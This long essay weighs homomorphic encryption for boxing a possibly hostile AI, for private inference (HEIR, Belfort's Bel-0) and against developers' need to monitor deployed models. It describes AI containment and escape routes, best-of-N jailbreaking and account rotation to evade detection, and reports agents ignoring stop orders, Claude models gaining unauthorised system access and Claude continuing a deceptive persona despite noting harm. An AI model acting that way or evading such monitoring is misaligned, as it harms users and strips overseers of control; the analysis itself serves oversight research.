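Andrew Trask built a small encrypted network in a 2017 tutorial, *Building Safe A.I.* He encrypted the weights, trained the network on readable data and kept the secret key himself. His first example learned the XOR function, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The second learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. This network had eight hidden units, processed about two reviews per second, and had classified 75.6% correctly after 1,042 training reviews. Trask chose an encryption scheme that was easy to explain, and warned that it might be less secure than the alternatives.

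Trask claimed that encrypting a network's weights has two benefits. It protects them from theft, so a company can train a valuable model on machines it does not trust. It also means the network produces only encrypted predictions, which presumably have no effect on the world because no one can understand them without the key. A human with the key can decrypt single predictions or unlock the whole AI, and the first option seemed safer to Trask. He listed "controlled superintelligence" among the possible applications: however intelligent the network became, it could output only gibberish without the key.

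He also wrote, misleadingly, that the outside world is encrypted from the AI's perspective. The film reviews are readable, and the network learns from them roughly as it would without encryption. Encryption restricts who can read its predictions but not what it can learn. Even in this demonstration, the program decrypts each prediction during training so the user can follow its progress.

In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) included Trask's idea in their discussion of boxing. They described an operator who decrypts the AI's output only when he wants to, and suggested that boxing may suit more limited forms of artificial general intelligence. Encryption supports their claim that outputs nobody has read cannot affect anyone, but not their claim that the operator can safely choose which ones to read.

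### While nobody decrypts anything

Some commenters on Christiano's post doubted that encryption was necessary even for this. One argued that an operator can simply choose not to read an output, and that an ordinary isolated program would leave less room for mistakes. Christiano replied that he wanted to rule out effects that nobody had thought of. Ordinary isolation blocks only the channels its designers know about, while the cryptographic proof covers every channel.

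The proof depends on the lattice problem being hard. Another commenter expected a superintelligence to break any code that humans had designed. Christiano answered that he could be wrong about the problem's difficulty, but that if he was right, no amount of intelligence would help the AI. His reply is sound, but the assumption now has to withstand attacks by AI systems as well as people. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), describes AI as a massive new capability for analysing codes, and hopes people will have more confidence in the problems it fails to break.

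Containment requires that the problem underlying the encryption also be hard for quantum computers, because the proof treats the machine and everything around it as a possible attacker, and physical processes can perform quantum computations. Anthropic's quantum algorithm of November 2026 therefore weakens the theoretical case for containment, but it is so far from practical that it gives little reason to expect an encrypted AI to affect its surroundings.

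The guarantee does not cover the computer that holds the key, which the operator must isolate by other means. It also does not cover how people react to knowing that the AI exists. Some commenters worried that a guard could be tempted by what a superintelligence might offer, even without hearing from it. Christiano replied that this danger begins as soon as someone has the code, whether or not they run it in a box.

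A developer who trains the model without encryption has already run it uncontained, and still has readable weights that anyone with access could run. *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024), a forum post about the practical side of AI containment, therefore considers encrypting the whole process, from training to safety evaluation. The keyholder would decrypt the model only if it passed the evaluation, and would otherwise learn only that it had failed.

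### Choosing what to decrypt

An AI whose outputs are never decrypted is safe but useless. Each bit that the keyholder decrypts gives the AI some influence, and k bits allow up to 2ᵏ possible outcomes. An answer of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry about 1,700 bits, so the AI could choose among about 2¹⁷⁰⁰ messages. The verifier narrows this choice to the messages that pass, so safety then depends on how good the verifier is.

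Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected in the comments on Christiano's post that a suitable verifier would probably never exist at the right time. The plan needs a period when people can build a hostile superintelligence and can prove that an AI it designed is friendly, but cannot build a friendly AI themselves, and Yudkowsky thought such a period very unlikely. The proof methods he had in mind would preserve the good intentions of an AI's programmers as the AI modified itself, but checking a finished AI from a hostile designer would require much stronger methods.

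Christiano replied that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and that the boxed AI could supply the proof along with its design. People would still need a formal language for defining friendliness, which he conceded might be as hard as the original problem. He also told another commenter that the weak point of his scheme was the friendliness test, not the quarantine. *FHE Can't Save Us* similarly says the scheme could come close to mathematical certainty if the evaluator can judge alignment correctly, but that this condition is a large part of the alignment problem.

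The argument for containment is more convincing for narrow tasks. Christiano suggested asking the AI for a short program that correctly predicts some physical data, and decrypting only a yes-or-no answer about whether it had found one. Encryption also suits mathematics, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. The keyholder could learn from a single bit that a theorem is true, without reading the proof.

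Much of what people want from an AI is harder to check. One commenter proposed having the AI write a textbook on building a friendly AI, so that human researchers could understand the theory and do the work themselves. Christiano said he would be very afraid of giving an untrusted AI such a powerful channel, even if several generations of researchers rewrote the book before anyone used it. A verifier can check a proof in the textbook, but it has no comparable test for whether the advice is honest or leaves out something important. Business plans and medical advice have the same problem. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that in some settings no efficient filter can distinguish harmful outputs from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The proof uses specially constructed models, so it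 rules out a universal filter but not a good verifier for a particular task.

The keyholder also has to trust the server to run the verifier, because a faulty or dishonest server could skip the check and return an encrypted 1.

The keyholder is another weak point, because the key that decrypts the verifier's bit can also decrypt a rejected answer. A commenter pointed out that a curious keyholder might look, and Christiano agreed. He hoped the operator could destroy the original key and keep a restricted one that decrypts only approved outputs, but standard FHE has no such key. He later thought indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides how a program works while still letting people run it, would suit the purpose better, though it would be even slower.

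The AI might also refuse to give a useful answer. In a follow-up post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Christiano compared it to a genie that would rather be released into another world than destroyed. The genie's owner can use that preference as leverage, most naturally when a program can check the solution. This works only if the owner knows what the genie wants.

When a run fails, the operator learns almost nothing about why. Christiano noted that nobody without the key can tell whether the AI has given up. A 0 from the verifier could mean a software error, a refusal or an answer that was nearly right. The operator could run more checks under encryption and decrypt the results, but each decrypted result gives the AI another channel to the outside. Researchers who find faults in a model by reading its outputs and examining its internal values would have to work without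 most of that evidence or give up much of the containment to get it.

Christiano later wrote that the cryptography in his post was fine, but that he no longer endorsed the idea or found it interesting.

### Terrisse's search for perfect secrecy

Lysandre Terrisse has tried to remove the box's dependence on unproven mathematics. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023) proposes using a quantum scheme by Min Liang. Perfect secrecy means that a ciphertext reveals nothing about its contents, even to someone with unlimited computing power. The scheme needed a quantum computer but should make programs at most three times slower. Terrisse still estimated about a 95% chance that a superintelligence could find a flaw in such a box, even with a proof of its secrecy and the approval of thousands of cryptographers.

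Four months later, Terrisse found in *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy* (2024) that the scheme was not perfectly secret. One basic operation flips a target bit if a control bit is 1 and does nothing if it is 0. In Liang's scheme, the ciphertext stayed the same whenever the data did, so the server could learn the control bit by checking whether the ciphertext had changed. Terrisse fixed this by updating the key as well, but only for a set of quantum operations too limited to run every program.

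*A solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) replaces homomorphic encryption with secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute on pieces of data that mean nothing separately. To share the number 5 among three parties, the user draws a random line that has height 5 at x = 0, such as 5 + 3x. The parties' shares are the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. To share the number 2, the user might draw 2 + 4x and hand out 6, 10 and 14. Each party adds its two shares, and the results, 14, 21 and 28, lie on the line 7 + 7x, which has height 7 at x = 0, the sum of 5 and 2. Real systems use finite number systems, in which one share reveals nothing about the secret.

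Multiplying the shares gives 48, 110 and 196, which lie on a curve with height 10 at x = 0, the right product. But another multiplication would produce a curve that three points can't determine, so the parties also exchange messages to turn the current curve back into a line with the same height at x = 0.

Terrisse used this method to run the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation that can in principle perform any computation, and it ran about three times slower than normal. The demonstration kept all three parties' shares on one computer, so this figure excludes network delays. A real box would need separate computers, which Terrisse recommends placing at least a kilometre apart.

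This approach relies on trust in the parties instead of a mathematical assumption. In the three-party version, any two parties can combine their shares and read everything. The user still has to decide whether the final answer is safe to read, and perfect secrecy doesn't help with that decision.

### The cost and control of a box

*FHE Can't Save Us* estimates that FHE makes computation between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times more expensive. At the low end, a training run that normally costs $100 million would cost $100 billion. In the post's formula, the cost doubles with each sequential operation. This is too pessimistic, because bootstrapping lets costs grow roughly in proportion to the amount of computation. But even in the post's optimistic case, where FHE makes computation ten times more expensive, the same run would cost $1 billion. AI companies invest in powerful models mainly to deploy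 them, so the author doubts that any would volunteer to pay this much for a system that restricts deployment.

A box that worked would also concentrate power. Whoever controlled the keys and the evaluation would decide whether and when to release a superintelligence, and the author thinks this could be as dangerous as a misaligned AI. Several institutions could share control by splitting the key. The author estimates that also splitting the computation among them would multiply the computing power FHE needs by another 100 or more. Terrisse's multi-party design avoids that combination by not using FHE.

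Faster encryption would make boxing more practical, but it would also help people avoid oversight. Terrisse worried that someone could use it to train a dangerous model on rented cloud machines without the authorities noticing. Perfect secrecy would add little to this risk, because Terrisse does not expect authorities to be able to break even ordinary FHE. Terrisse considers today's FHE too slow to be useful for hiding the training of a superintelligence.

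## The view that the provider should be unable to read its users' data

People who want encrypted AI for privacy want users to be able to read everything the model writes to them, and the company running the model to read nothing. This is a simpler aim than that of a cryptographic box, which keeps an AI's answers from everyone until a keyholder decrypts them. Encryption also stops the provider from spotting misuse, but they are more worried about what the provider could do with users' data.

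### Why a promise is weaker than encryption

Many AI providers offer business customers "zero data retention", a commitment not to keep requests after the model has answered them. The provider's machines still have to read each request to process it. De Poorter argues that a promise cannot prevent an acquisition, a change in terms or a breach. Tinfoil (2025), a company that sells private AI services, adds that even if messages are encrypted on their way to OpenAI, OpenAI still has sensitive information that it could hand over to the police. A court order may also force an honest provider to break its promise. If the provider has only ciphertexts and no key, a court, a hacker or a new owner can get only ciphertexts from it.

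Some providers also seem to break their promises without any outside pressure. According to *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026), the security company Dragos reported evidence in November 2026 of privacy failures at several companies that run AI models for others. Some of the affected requests had specified zero data retention. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many such companies, responded by removing 125 of their endpoints from its zero-retention list. Kang complains that customers have no evidence that the software handling their requests follows the policy.

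Breaches are also common, and IBM found that 82% of those in 2023 involved data stored in the cloud, according to Fortune's *besides keeping data safe this emerging tech could be a key trust* (2024). This figure supports encryption in general more than FHE, because ordinary encryption can protect stored data. FHE also protects data during computation. In TechRadar's *This company believes to have the solution to ChatGPT privacy problems*, Pascal Paillier, the chief technology officer of the French encryption company Zama, objects that with services that call themselves end-to-end encrypted, the user encrypts the data but the server decrypts it, so the encryption is "just in transit".

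Zama's *Homomorphic Encryption and LLM* compares encrypted AI to messaging apps, where people already expect that the company cannot read their conversations. The comparison explains the appeal but understates the difficulty, because a messaging server only has to deliver a message, while an AI server has to compute an answer from it.

Jeremy Kun, who works on Google's homomorphic encryption software, states the guarantee in its strongest form on his blog, Math ∩ Programming. He writes that unless someone breaks the cryptography, the computer running the program never gets "even a single bit of information" about the inputs, the outputs or anything in between. Anyone can check this guarantee because it is a mathematical statement. There is more reason to doubt Zama's and Belfort's claims about speed and price, since both sell the technology.

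The privacy case is strongest for data that people cannot change after a leak. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives the example of a human genome, which can identify a person even without a name attached, reveals information about relatives, and cannot be replaced like a password. Someone who wants a prediction from a genomic model available only as an online service can disclose the genome, do without the prediction, or use a method that lets the server process the genome without reading it. Companies face a similar choice with trade secrets. De Poorter cites Samsung, which banned ChatGPT after employees leaked internal information to it, and says that most companies now either withhold their most confidential material from AI or buy costly machines to run smaller models themselves.

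Encryption still leaves the provider with some information. Belfort acknowledges that its server sees when a request arrives, how large it is and which network address it came from. A court could demand these records, and they might show that a law firm used the service heavily on the night before a merger.

Users also have to trust the software on their own device, which handles the unencrypted prompt and holds the key. In Belfort's public demonstration, this software is a web page that Belfort supplies. A provider that can change the page could add code that copies prompts, by choice or because a court or a hacker forced it to. To make itself unable to read its users' data, a provider would need to let outsiders inspect this software and make it hard to change unnoticed.

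### Small models with Google's HEIR

HEIR is Google's open-source compiler for homomorphic encryption. It converts an ordinary program, including a trained neural network, into one that computes on encrypted data. Without such a tool, a specialist has to decide how to pack numbers into ciphertexts and where to use bootstrapping.

Kun reports times for four small models on a single thread of an ordinary processor. The credit-card fraud detector takes about two seconds per transaction on encrypted data and half a millisecond on readable data, so encryption makes it about 4,000 times slower. This is an easy case, because the input fits in one ciphertext and the model needs no bootstrapping. The time excludes the network connection and the upload of each user's keys. A model that detects unusual network traffic takes 30 seconds, a recommendation model five minutes, and a ten-layer neural network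 that recognises a spoken trigger word 20 minutes. The larger examples need 60 to 90 GiB of memory.

A graphics processor (GPU) reduces the slowdown from encryption. Kun's colleagues ran the recommendation model on encrypted data in about half a second on one GPU, compared with ten milliseconds for unencrypted data on an ordinary processor. The encrypted run took about 50 times as long, although the two runs used different kinds of hardware. Kun concludes that for some small problems the times "could be called reasonable if you squint".

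The HEIR compiler does not yet make encryption routine for developers. They still have to prepare each model by hand before compiling it, and they need expert knowledge to balance precision against speed.

### Bel-0, an encrypted language model

Belfort, a spin-off from the Belgian university KU Leuven, released Bel-0 on 30 November 2026. The company had raised $6 million the year before (Tech.eu, *KU Leuven spinoff Belfort unveils encrypted-compute accelerator and raises $6M*, 2025). Bel-0 runs Llama 3.1 8B, with Meta's original weights, on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. It is the most direct evidence so far on whether a provider can offer a useful language model without reading what people type.

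The launch post gives a rounded speed of two tokens per second, and Belfort's limitations page gives 1.7. According to Faisal, the first token arrives after 4.8 seconds, so an answer of 100 tokens takes about a minute.

The encryption hardly changes the model's answers. Faisal reports a test with 1,000 prompts and 304,061 tokens in which Bel-0 chose a different token from the unencrypted model in 0.028% of cases, or about 85 tokens, so at most 85 of the 1,000 answers differed. Most of these cases were probably near-ties between two candidates, where a tiny numerical error can change the choice. 4Nieuws' *Belfort AI* (2026) reports that WIRED got wrong answers from Bel-0, for example about restaurants in a part of Brooklyn, but a model this small makes such mistakes without encryption too.

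The limits on use are much tighter than an ordinary chatbot's. A request can have at most 513 tokens, including the answer, and the prompt at most 128, or roughly 100 English words. The encrypted cache of attention keys and values grows with every token and has to stay in GPU memory, so Belfort fixed a short length and tuned the precision of the encryption for it. Longer requests would require splitting the cache across several ciphertexts, adapting the attention computation to that split, and tuning the precision again. For the same reason, Bel-0 keeps no history, so a follow-up question starts a new conversation.

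Bel-0 also serves only one user at a time, which makes each token very expensive. According to 4Nieuws, WIRED reports that it costs more than 600 times as much as an ordinary language model and runs at about a seventieth of the speed, producing two words per second instead of 140. The cost and speed figures are roughly consistent if each system has a single user. An ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B fits on one GPU, so a system that takes 70 times as long on eight GPUs uses 560 times as much GPU time.

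But the real gap is larger, because commercial providers serve many users at once on each GPU. Faisal gives 5.6 million tokens per dollar for the same model without encryption and 2,800 for Bel-0, a factor of 2,000. The preview's gap is larger still, because the 2,800 is Belfort's estimate of what several users sharing one B200 could reach. The preview's eight GPUs produce about 6,100 tokens an hour. If renting each GPU costs $4 an hour (an assumed price), that is about 190 tokens per dollar, and an ordinary service would be roughly 30,000 times cheaper.

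### One key for everyone

In Bel-0's design, each user has a secret key that never leaves their device. Belfort's chief technology officer, Michiel Van Beirendonck, says in the launch post that nobody can read the data, "neither us nor the cloud provider". In the public preview, however, all users share one key, whose seed Belfort has published. Belfort and its cloud provider are best placed to decrypt the data, because the ciphertexts pass through their machines.

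According to 4Nieuws, WIRED reported that the shared key is stored on Belfort's server, which would in principle let the company decrypt conversations, and that users should not trust the demonstration with secrets. Belfort writes on its own limitations page that anyone who obtains a ciphertext poses this risk, not just the company.

Their reasons also differ, but both can be true. WIRED found that generating a set of keys takes an hour, which would put off most people who want to try a chatbot. Belfort points out that storing separate evaluation keys for a thousand users would take 45 terabytes. Each user would also have to upload 45 GB once, which takes another hour at 100 megabits per second.

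Belfort disclosed all this on launch day, but not where most people would see it. The launch post tells readers to use only test data and does not mention the shared key. The chat page invites people to ask "even what you'd never tell the cloud", suggests sensitive questions about health and finance, and says that only the user can read the answer. The same page also warns against submitting real sensitive data. The Belgian newspaper *De Tijd* reported that users could be certain nobody was reading along, which was wrong for the public version.

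The shared key does not invalidate Bel-0 as a test of feasibility. Sharing a key saves storage and set-up time but does not speed up the computation, and Belfort says its testers have already used their own keys. The preview therefore shows how fast an encrypted language model can run, but it does not yet give its users the privacy that encryption is meant to provide.

### The academic systems of 2026

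Belfort says Bel-0 is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototype, Sylph. Faisal puts Sylph's speed at 0.083 tokens per second, or 12 seconds per token. Other academic systems are even slower, but they use less hardware and are often tested on a different task.

Yu and colleagues' system, Cachemir, takes 1.61 minutes to generate one token of Llama 3 8B on a single Nvidia A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. They calculated this total from timings of the parts of one layer. Each layer takes 3.02 seconds on the GPU, including 1.78 seconds of bootstrapping. On an ordinary server processor, a layer takes 478 seconds, or more than four hours per token for all 32 layers.

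Fan and colleagues ran all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B on a 128-token input in 366 seconds, using one Nvidia H100 GPU. This is the time to process a whole prompt once, so it is more comparable to Bel-0's 4.8 seconds before the first token than to its speed afterwards. If Belfort measured those 4.8 seconds on a full-length prompt, Bel-0 is about 76 times faster. Bel-0's use of eight GPUs instead of one could explain at most a factor of eight, which leaves a factor of nearly ten for the newer GPU model and better software.

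Galanopoulos and colleagues studied DNAGPT, a far smaller model with 0.1 billion parameters. Their system took 1.86 hours to classify one stretch of 600 DNA letters, which the model reads as 103 tokens. The encrypted model gave the same label as the unencrypted one. They used one accelerator with 80 GB of memory, which was too little for a version that kept everything encrypted on the server. In the version that worked, the server does the multiplications and additions, then sends encrypted intermediate values to the client. The client decrypts them, computes functions such as softmax exactly, encrypts the results and sends them back.

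This exchange happens more than 10,000 times per classification. Both sides ran on the same machine in the experiment, so the 1.86 hours include no network delays. The exchange also removes the need for bootstrapping, but it reveals enough of the model's working for a client to reconstruct the weights with little effort. Bel-0 runs without this help from the client.

| System | Model | Hardware | Task | Time |
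|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEIR (Math ∩ Programming) | Three-layer fraud detector | One processor thread | Classify one transaction | 2 seconds |
| Bel-0 (Belfort) | Llama 3.1 8B | Eight B200 GPUs | Generate one token | 0.6 seconds |
| Cachemir (Yu and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | One A100 GPU | Generate one token | 97 seconds, calculated from parts |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | One H100 GPU | Process a 128-token prompt once | 366 seconds |
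| Galanopoulos and colleagues | DNAGPT, 0.1 billion parameters | One 80 GB accelerator, with help from the client | Classify one DNA sequence | 6,683 seconds |

Among the last four models, the one with the fewest parameters took the longest, so a model's size is a poor predictor of its speed under encryption unless the software and hardware are comparable. For the same reason, one slow result is weak evidence that a task is infeasible.

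### What a provider could deploy now

Running small classifiers is the most practical use of homomorphic encryption. A bank could wait two seconds for a fraud check on an encrypted transaction, and a GPU would probably shorten the wait.

An encrypted language model with eight billion parameters is fast enough for work that can run overnight. Belfort suggests classifying documents, extracting fields and summarising records. In eight hours, Bel-0's hardware could produce about 6,000 one-word classifications or 460 summaries of 100 tokens. At the assumed rent of $4 per GPU-hour, each classification would cost about four cents and each summary about 56 cents. Some law firms and hospitals might pay this. But prompts are currently limited to 100 words, which rules out most real documents, so Belfort has to raise that limit before even these uses are practical.

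The strongest current models are far too large to run encrypted in practice. According to WIRED, the largest have hundreds of billions of parameters. If the time per token grows in proportion to size, a model with 400 billion would need about half a minute per token on hardware like Bel-0's, but the hardware would run out of memory first. Yu and colleagues found that the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model already take up hundreds of gigabytes in the form that encrypted computation requires. Many large models also save work by running only some of their parts for each token. A server that cannot read the token cannot determine which parts to skip, so it would have to run them all. The slowdown would affect AI agents most, because they write long chains of reasoning before they act. At Bel-0's speed, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than an hour and a half. Lim and colleagues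 wrote earlier in 2026 that encrypted language models "remain far from practical deployment", which is still true for models of this size.

The privacy argument is weaker for public models that users can run themselves. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B and run it on a good personal computer, which keeps the data private at full speed and almost no cost. Galanopoulos and colleagues concede that a client who may have DNAGPT, which is also public, should simply run it locally. Encryption is worthwhile only when the owner will not hand over the model or when the model is too large for the client's machines. The best commercial models meet both conditions, but FHE cannot yet run them. For now, the most plausible customers are owners of small, specialised models, for example in medicine or finance, who want to sell predictions without giving away the weights. Customers who want private access to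 a large model can use sealed hardware, which is much faster than FHE but requires them to trust the chip.

### Belfort's plans for 2027 to 2029

Belfort's next model, Bel-1, is due in 2027. Faisal reports that it will have 27 billion parameters and fewer, wider layers than ordinary models. This design should suit encryption, because each layer adds sequential rounds of bootstrapping, while a wider layer can fill ciphertexts that would otherwise be partly empty. Belfort also plans to serve several users at once in 2027 and to let each user or organisation generate its own key. It is aiming for 70 billion parameters in a later model, Bel-2. Custom chips are to follow, and by 2029 Belfort wants encrypted AI in the cloud to cost less than running models in-house.

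These are all forecasts by a company that needs customers and investors. Individual keys are the safest forecast because testers already have them. Serving several users at once is also plausible, although Belfort extrapolated its estimate of 2,800 tokens per dollar from its benchmarks. The larger models and the chips depend on engineering that Belfort has not yet demonstrated.

The 2029 target is also easier to meet than it sounds. A company that buys its own GPUs pays for them even when they sit idle, so an encrypted service could be cheaper than that and still cost many times more than an ordinary cloud model. Customers who care little about privacy would have no reason to switch, and encrypted AI would remain a product for those with the most sensitive data.

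## The view that the developer must be able to observe its deployed model

The developers of the strongest models have begun to keep more of what people type, while Belfort is trying to stop providers from reading it. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has stored prompts to its most capable Claude models, and the answers, for 30 days. Business customers who previously had zero data retention had to accept this to use the new models, and many declined, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026). In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that it might lose business unless its competitors adopted a similar one.

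The developers argue that they are responsible for what a model does but cannot foresee everything people will ask of it or every way it will fail. They learn much of this from real use. A developer that cannot read any exchanges cannot stop an attack in progress, find out how it worked, or check whether a fix has helped. An unnoticed attack can do more damage with a more capable model, so Anthropic requires storage only for models above certain capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of these, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic added on 9 November 2026.

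Developers also want to catch models that misbehave without a malicious user. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI gives the example of an AI agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. Anthropic makes the same point in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, and in July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A user who gives an agent a long task may not be watching when it misbehaves.

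### Five monitoring tasks

Zero data retention limits what the developer can observe much less than encryption does, because the provider can still check each request while the model processes it. When the client holds the key to an encrypted service, the provider never has readable text to check, and studying the ciphertexts is no substitute. How much the developer loses depends on what it is trying to do.

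The most urgent reason to observe a deployed model is to block harmful answers before users receive them. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that score requests and answers for harm, on all traffic, including that of customers with zero retention. A simpler check is hash matching, in which software computes a short fingerprint of an uploaded file and looks it up in a list of fingerprints of known abuse material. Hash matching produced 12,614 (84%) of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent in the first half of 2026 to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. It cannot work on ciphertexts, because encrypting the same image again produces a different ciphertext. The developer could block harmful content only if its checks ran under encryption too.

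Other attacks become visible only when the developer compares many requests. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of slightly different wordings of the same prompt until the model complies. Suppose each variation independently has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards. An attacker who tries 300 variations succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the developer closes the account after ten blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 10%.

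The attacker can respond by opening more accounts. With 29 accounts and ten attempts on each, the chance of success is back to about 95%. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fake-news producer in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to avoid limits and detection. To stop such people, a developer has to store requests and compare them across accounts. On an encrypted service, the developer could still see 300 requests of similar size arrive within an hour, but it couldn't distinguish them from those of a company sorting 300 invoices.

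To investigate an incident afterwards, a developer needs the full exchanges, which show what the attacker wanted and what the model supplied. Keeping the ciphertexts would not help, because only the client could decrypt them, and a client who is an attacker has no reason to. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says the company's investigators also use information from partners and public sources. For example, a tip from OpenAI led them to an account producing political posts in Kenya in batches of 50. A developer that saw only ciphertexts could act on such a tip but could not check whether it was right.

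A developer needs a random sample of readable exchanges to measure how often a failure occurs. If the exchanges are encrypted, it can count requests but not failures. Clients could volunteer transcripts, but people who misuse the model would not, so the sample would understate misuse. Reading exchanges can also clear people of suspicion. When Anthropic examined 30 days of biological research linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 separate projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some could also have harmful uses. If Anthropic had been unable to read the exchanges, it could only have banned all of these institutions' researchers or trusted all of them.

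Failures that nobody has thought to test for are the hardest to find, because no classifier has been built to detect them. Finding them requires surveying ordinary use without knowing in advance what to look for. In December 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a tool that does this without people having to read many conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Clio then groups similar summaries, discards groups too small to protect anyone's identity, and gives the rest titles that analysts can browse. In one case, this revealed a network of accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines. The individual conversations might not have broken any rule, but the accounts all used prompts with the same structure.

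By March 2025, Anthropic was combining Clio with classifiers and hierarchical summarization, which summarizes single exchanges and then summarizes the summaries. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced systems that scan a customer's recent traffic for patterns of serious misuse without the developer's employees reading it. All these methods reduce how much text people read, but the software still needs the text in readable form.

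| Task | Data the developer needs | What remains when the server sees only ciphertexts |
|---|---|---|
| Block a harmful answer in real time | The readable request and answer, before delivery | Nothing, unless the check itself runs under encryption |
| Link many requests | Stored exchanges, plus account and network records | Account and network records, timing and volume |
| Investigate an incident afterwards | Full exchanges and account records | Account records and outside tips; exchanges only if the client supplies them |
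| Measure how often a failure occurs | A random sample of readable exchanges | The total number of requests, and any transcripts that clients volunteer |
| Find failures nobody tested for | Readable exchanges from ordinary use, or summaries of them | Complaints, press reports and volunteered transcripts |

### Three cases from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes an app studio in China that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to run most of the profiles on them. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 invented personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, who bought coins to keep chatting. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but only about a quarter of the profiles were real people. The studio paid them, and they also handled video calls, which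 Claude could not do.

Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed the deception or the payments. Anthropic sampled the exchanges and found that Claude had stayed in character in nearly all of them. In a few, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning, sometimes after a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but continued. Reading the exchanges therefore exposed a weakness in the model as well as a fraud. Anthropic banned the accounts and gave details to Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

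In another case, the users of three accounts were planning propaganda campaigns for Iranian state institutions. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Iran, so they had registered with foreign phone numbers and disguised their location with virtual private networks. But they repeatedly named their locations, employers and roles in their conversations. Anthropic checked these details against public sources and the official footers on the users' documents, tied each account to an institution, and banned all three. On an encrypted service, Anthropic would have had only the phone numbers and network addresses, which the users had chosen to mislead it.

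The third case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to engineer versions of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, that would spread more easily and evade immunity, and a military institute was to carry out the work. Such research can help vaccine development, but it can also make a pathogen more dangerous. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform sent its traffic through machines in the United States and used a zero-retention service to hide the content.

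The platform's developers also used Claude for their own work, through accounts outside the zero-retention service. On these accounts, they described their customers and had Claude write much of the code for a system that would send sensitive biology requests to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped partners take down the relays, and informed governments and other AI companies. The operator regained access within days, and the scientists kept using Claude through companies that offered zero retention.

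This case strongly supports the developers' view. People who wanted to avoid scrutiny chose a private channel, and Anthropic learned most about them where they neglected to use it. Encryption would have made that channel even more private, and it would have prevented the classifier from reading the request that started the investigation.

Anthropic warns that it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. These cases show that a developer can find serious misuse by reading usage, but not what share of misuse it finds that way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) is also a selection of cases, including romance scams and covert influence campaigns.

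### How long developers keep conversations

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs from its API for up to 30 days by default, and these logs may include prompts and answers. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic keeps data from Covered Models for at least 30 days, then deletes it automatically unless it has flagged the exchange or has a legal reason to keep it.

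Anthropic may keep flagged conversations much longer than others. If its safety systems flag a consumer's chat as a violation, it may keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. The same limits apply to its commercial products. By default, no employee can read the conversations Anthropic stores from Covered Models. A small group of approved reviewers can open one when, for example, the automated systems flag it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

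Both companies make exceptions for customers with zero data retention. Anthropic lets eligible organisations use its Fable models without retention for internal business purposes, but only until its replacement system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, is ready. Anthropic can withdraw this permission, for instance in response to misuse. It planned to introduce the replacement in phases from autumn 2026. The new system lets customers store the logs in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software scans the logs and sends any warnings to the customer's staff, who decide what to do.

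OpenAI keeps no prompts or answers from zero-retention customers, except images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Its new system, Private Safety Processing, leaves the content with the customer or encrypts it under the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers after written notice. If it does so to investigate or prevent a severe risk, its staff may read flagged content.

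The customer's keys in these systems protect stored logs, but unlike FHE, they do not let the developer's software analyse the logs while they stay encrypted. DeepLearning.AI points out that the software has to decrypt the data to scan it, so the company's systems can read the content even if the company promises that its employees cannot. This protection may be enough for a customer worried mainly about a curious employee, but it does less for one who fears that a court or a hacker could take control of the software.

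### Why testing before release is not enough

A developer that could not watch its model might try to compensate with more thorough testing. It could still test the unencrypted model, which gives almost exactly the same answers as the encrypted version. The developer would then know how the model responds to any prompt it had thought to try, but not which prompts people were sending.

Observing a deployed model matters partly because testing can miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 exchanges, a test of 10,000 exchanges would have about a 90% chance of finding nothing. A service handling ten million exchanges a day would produce about 100 such failures daily, and a developer that could read them would soon have many examples to study.

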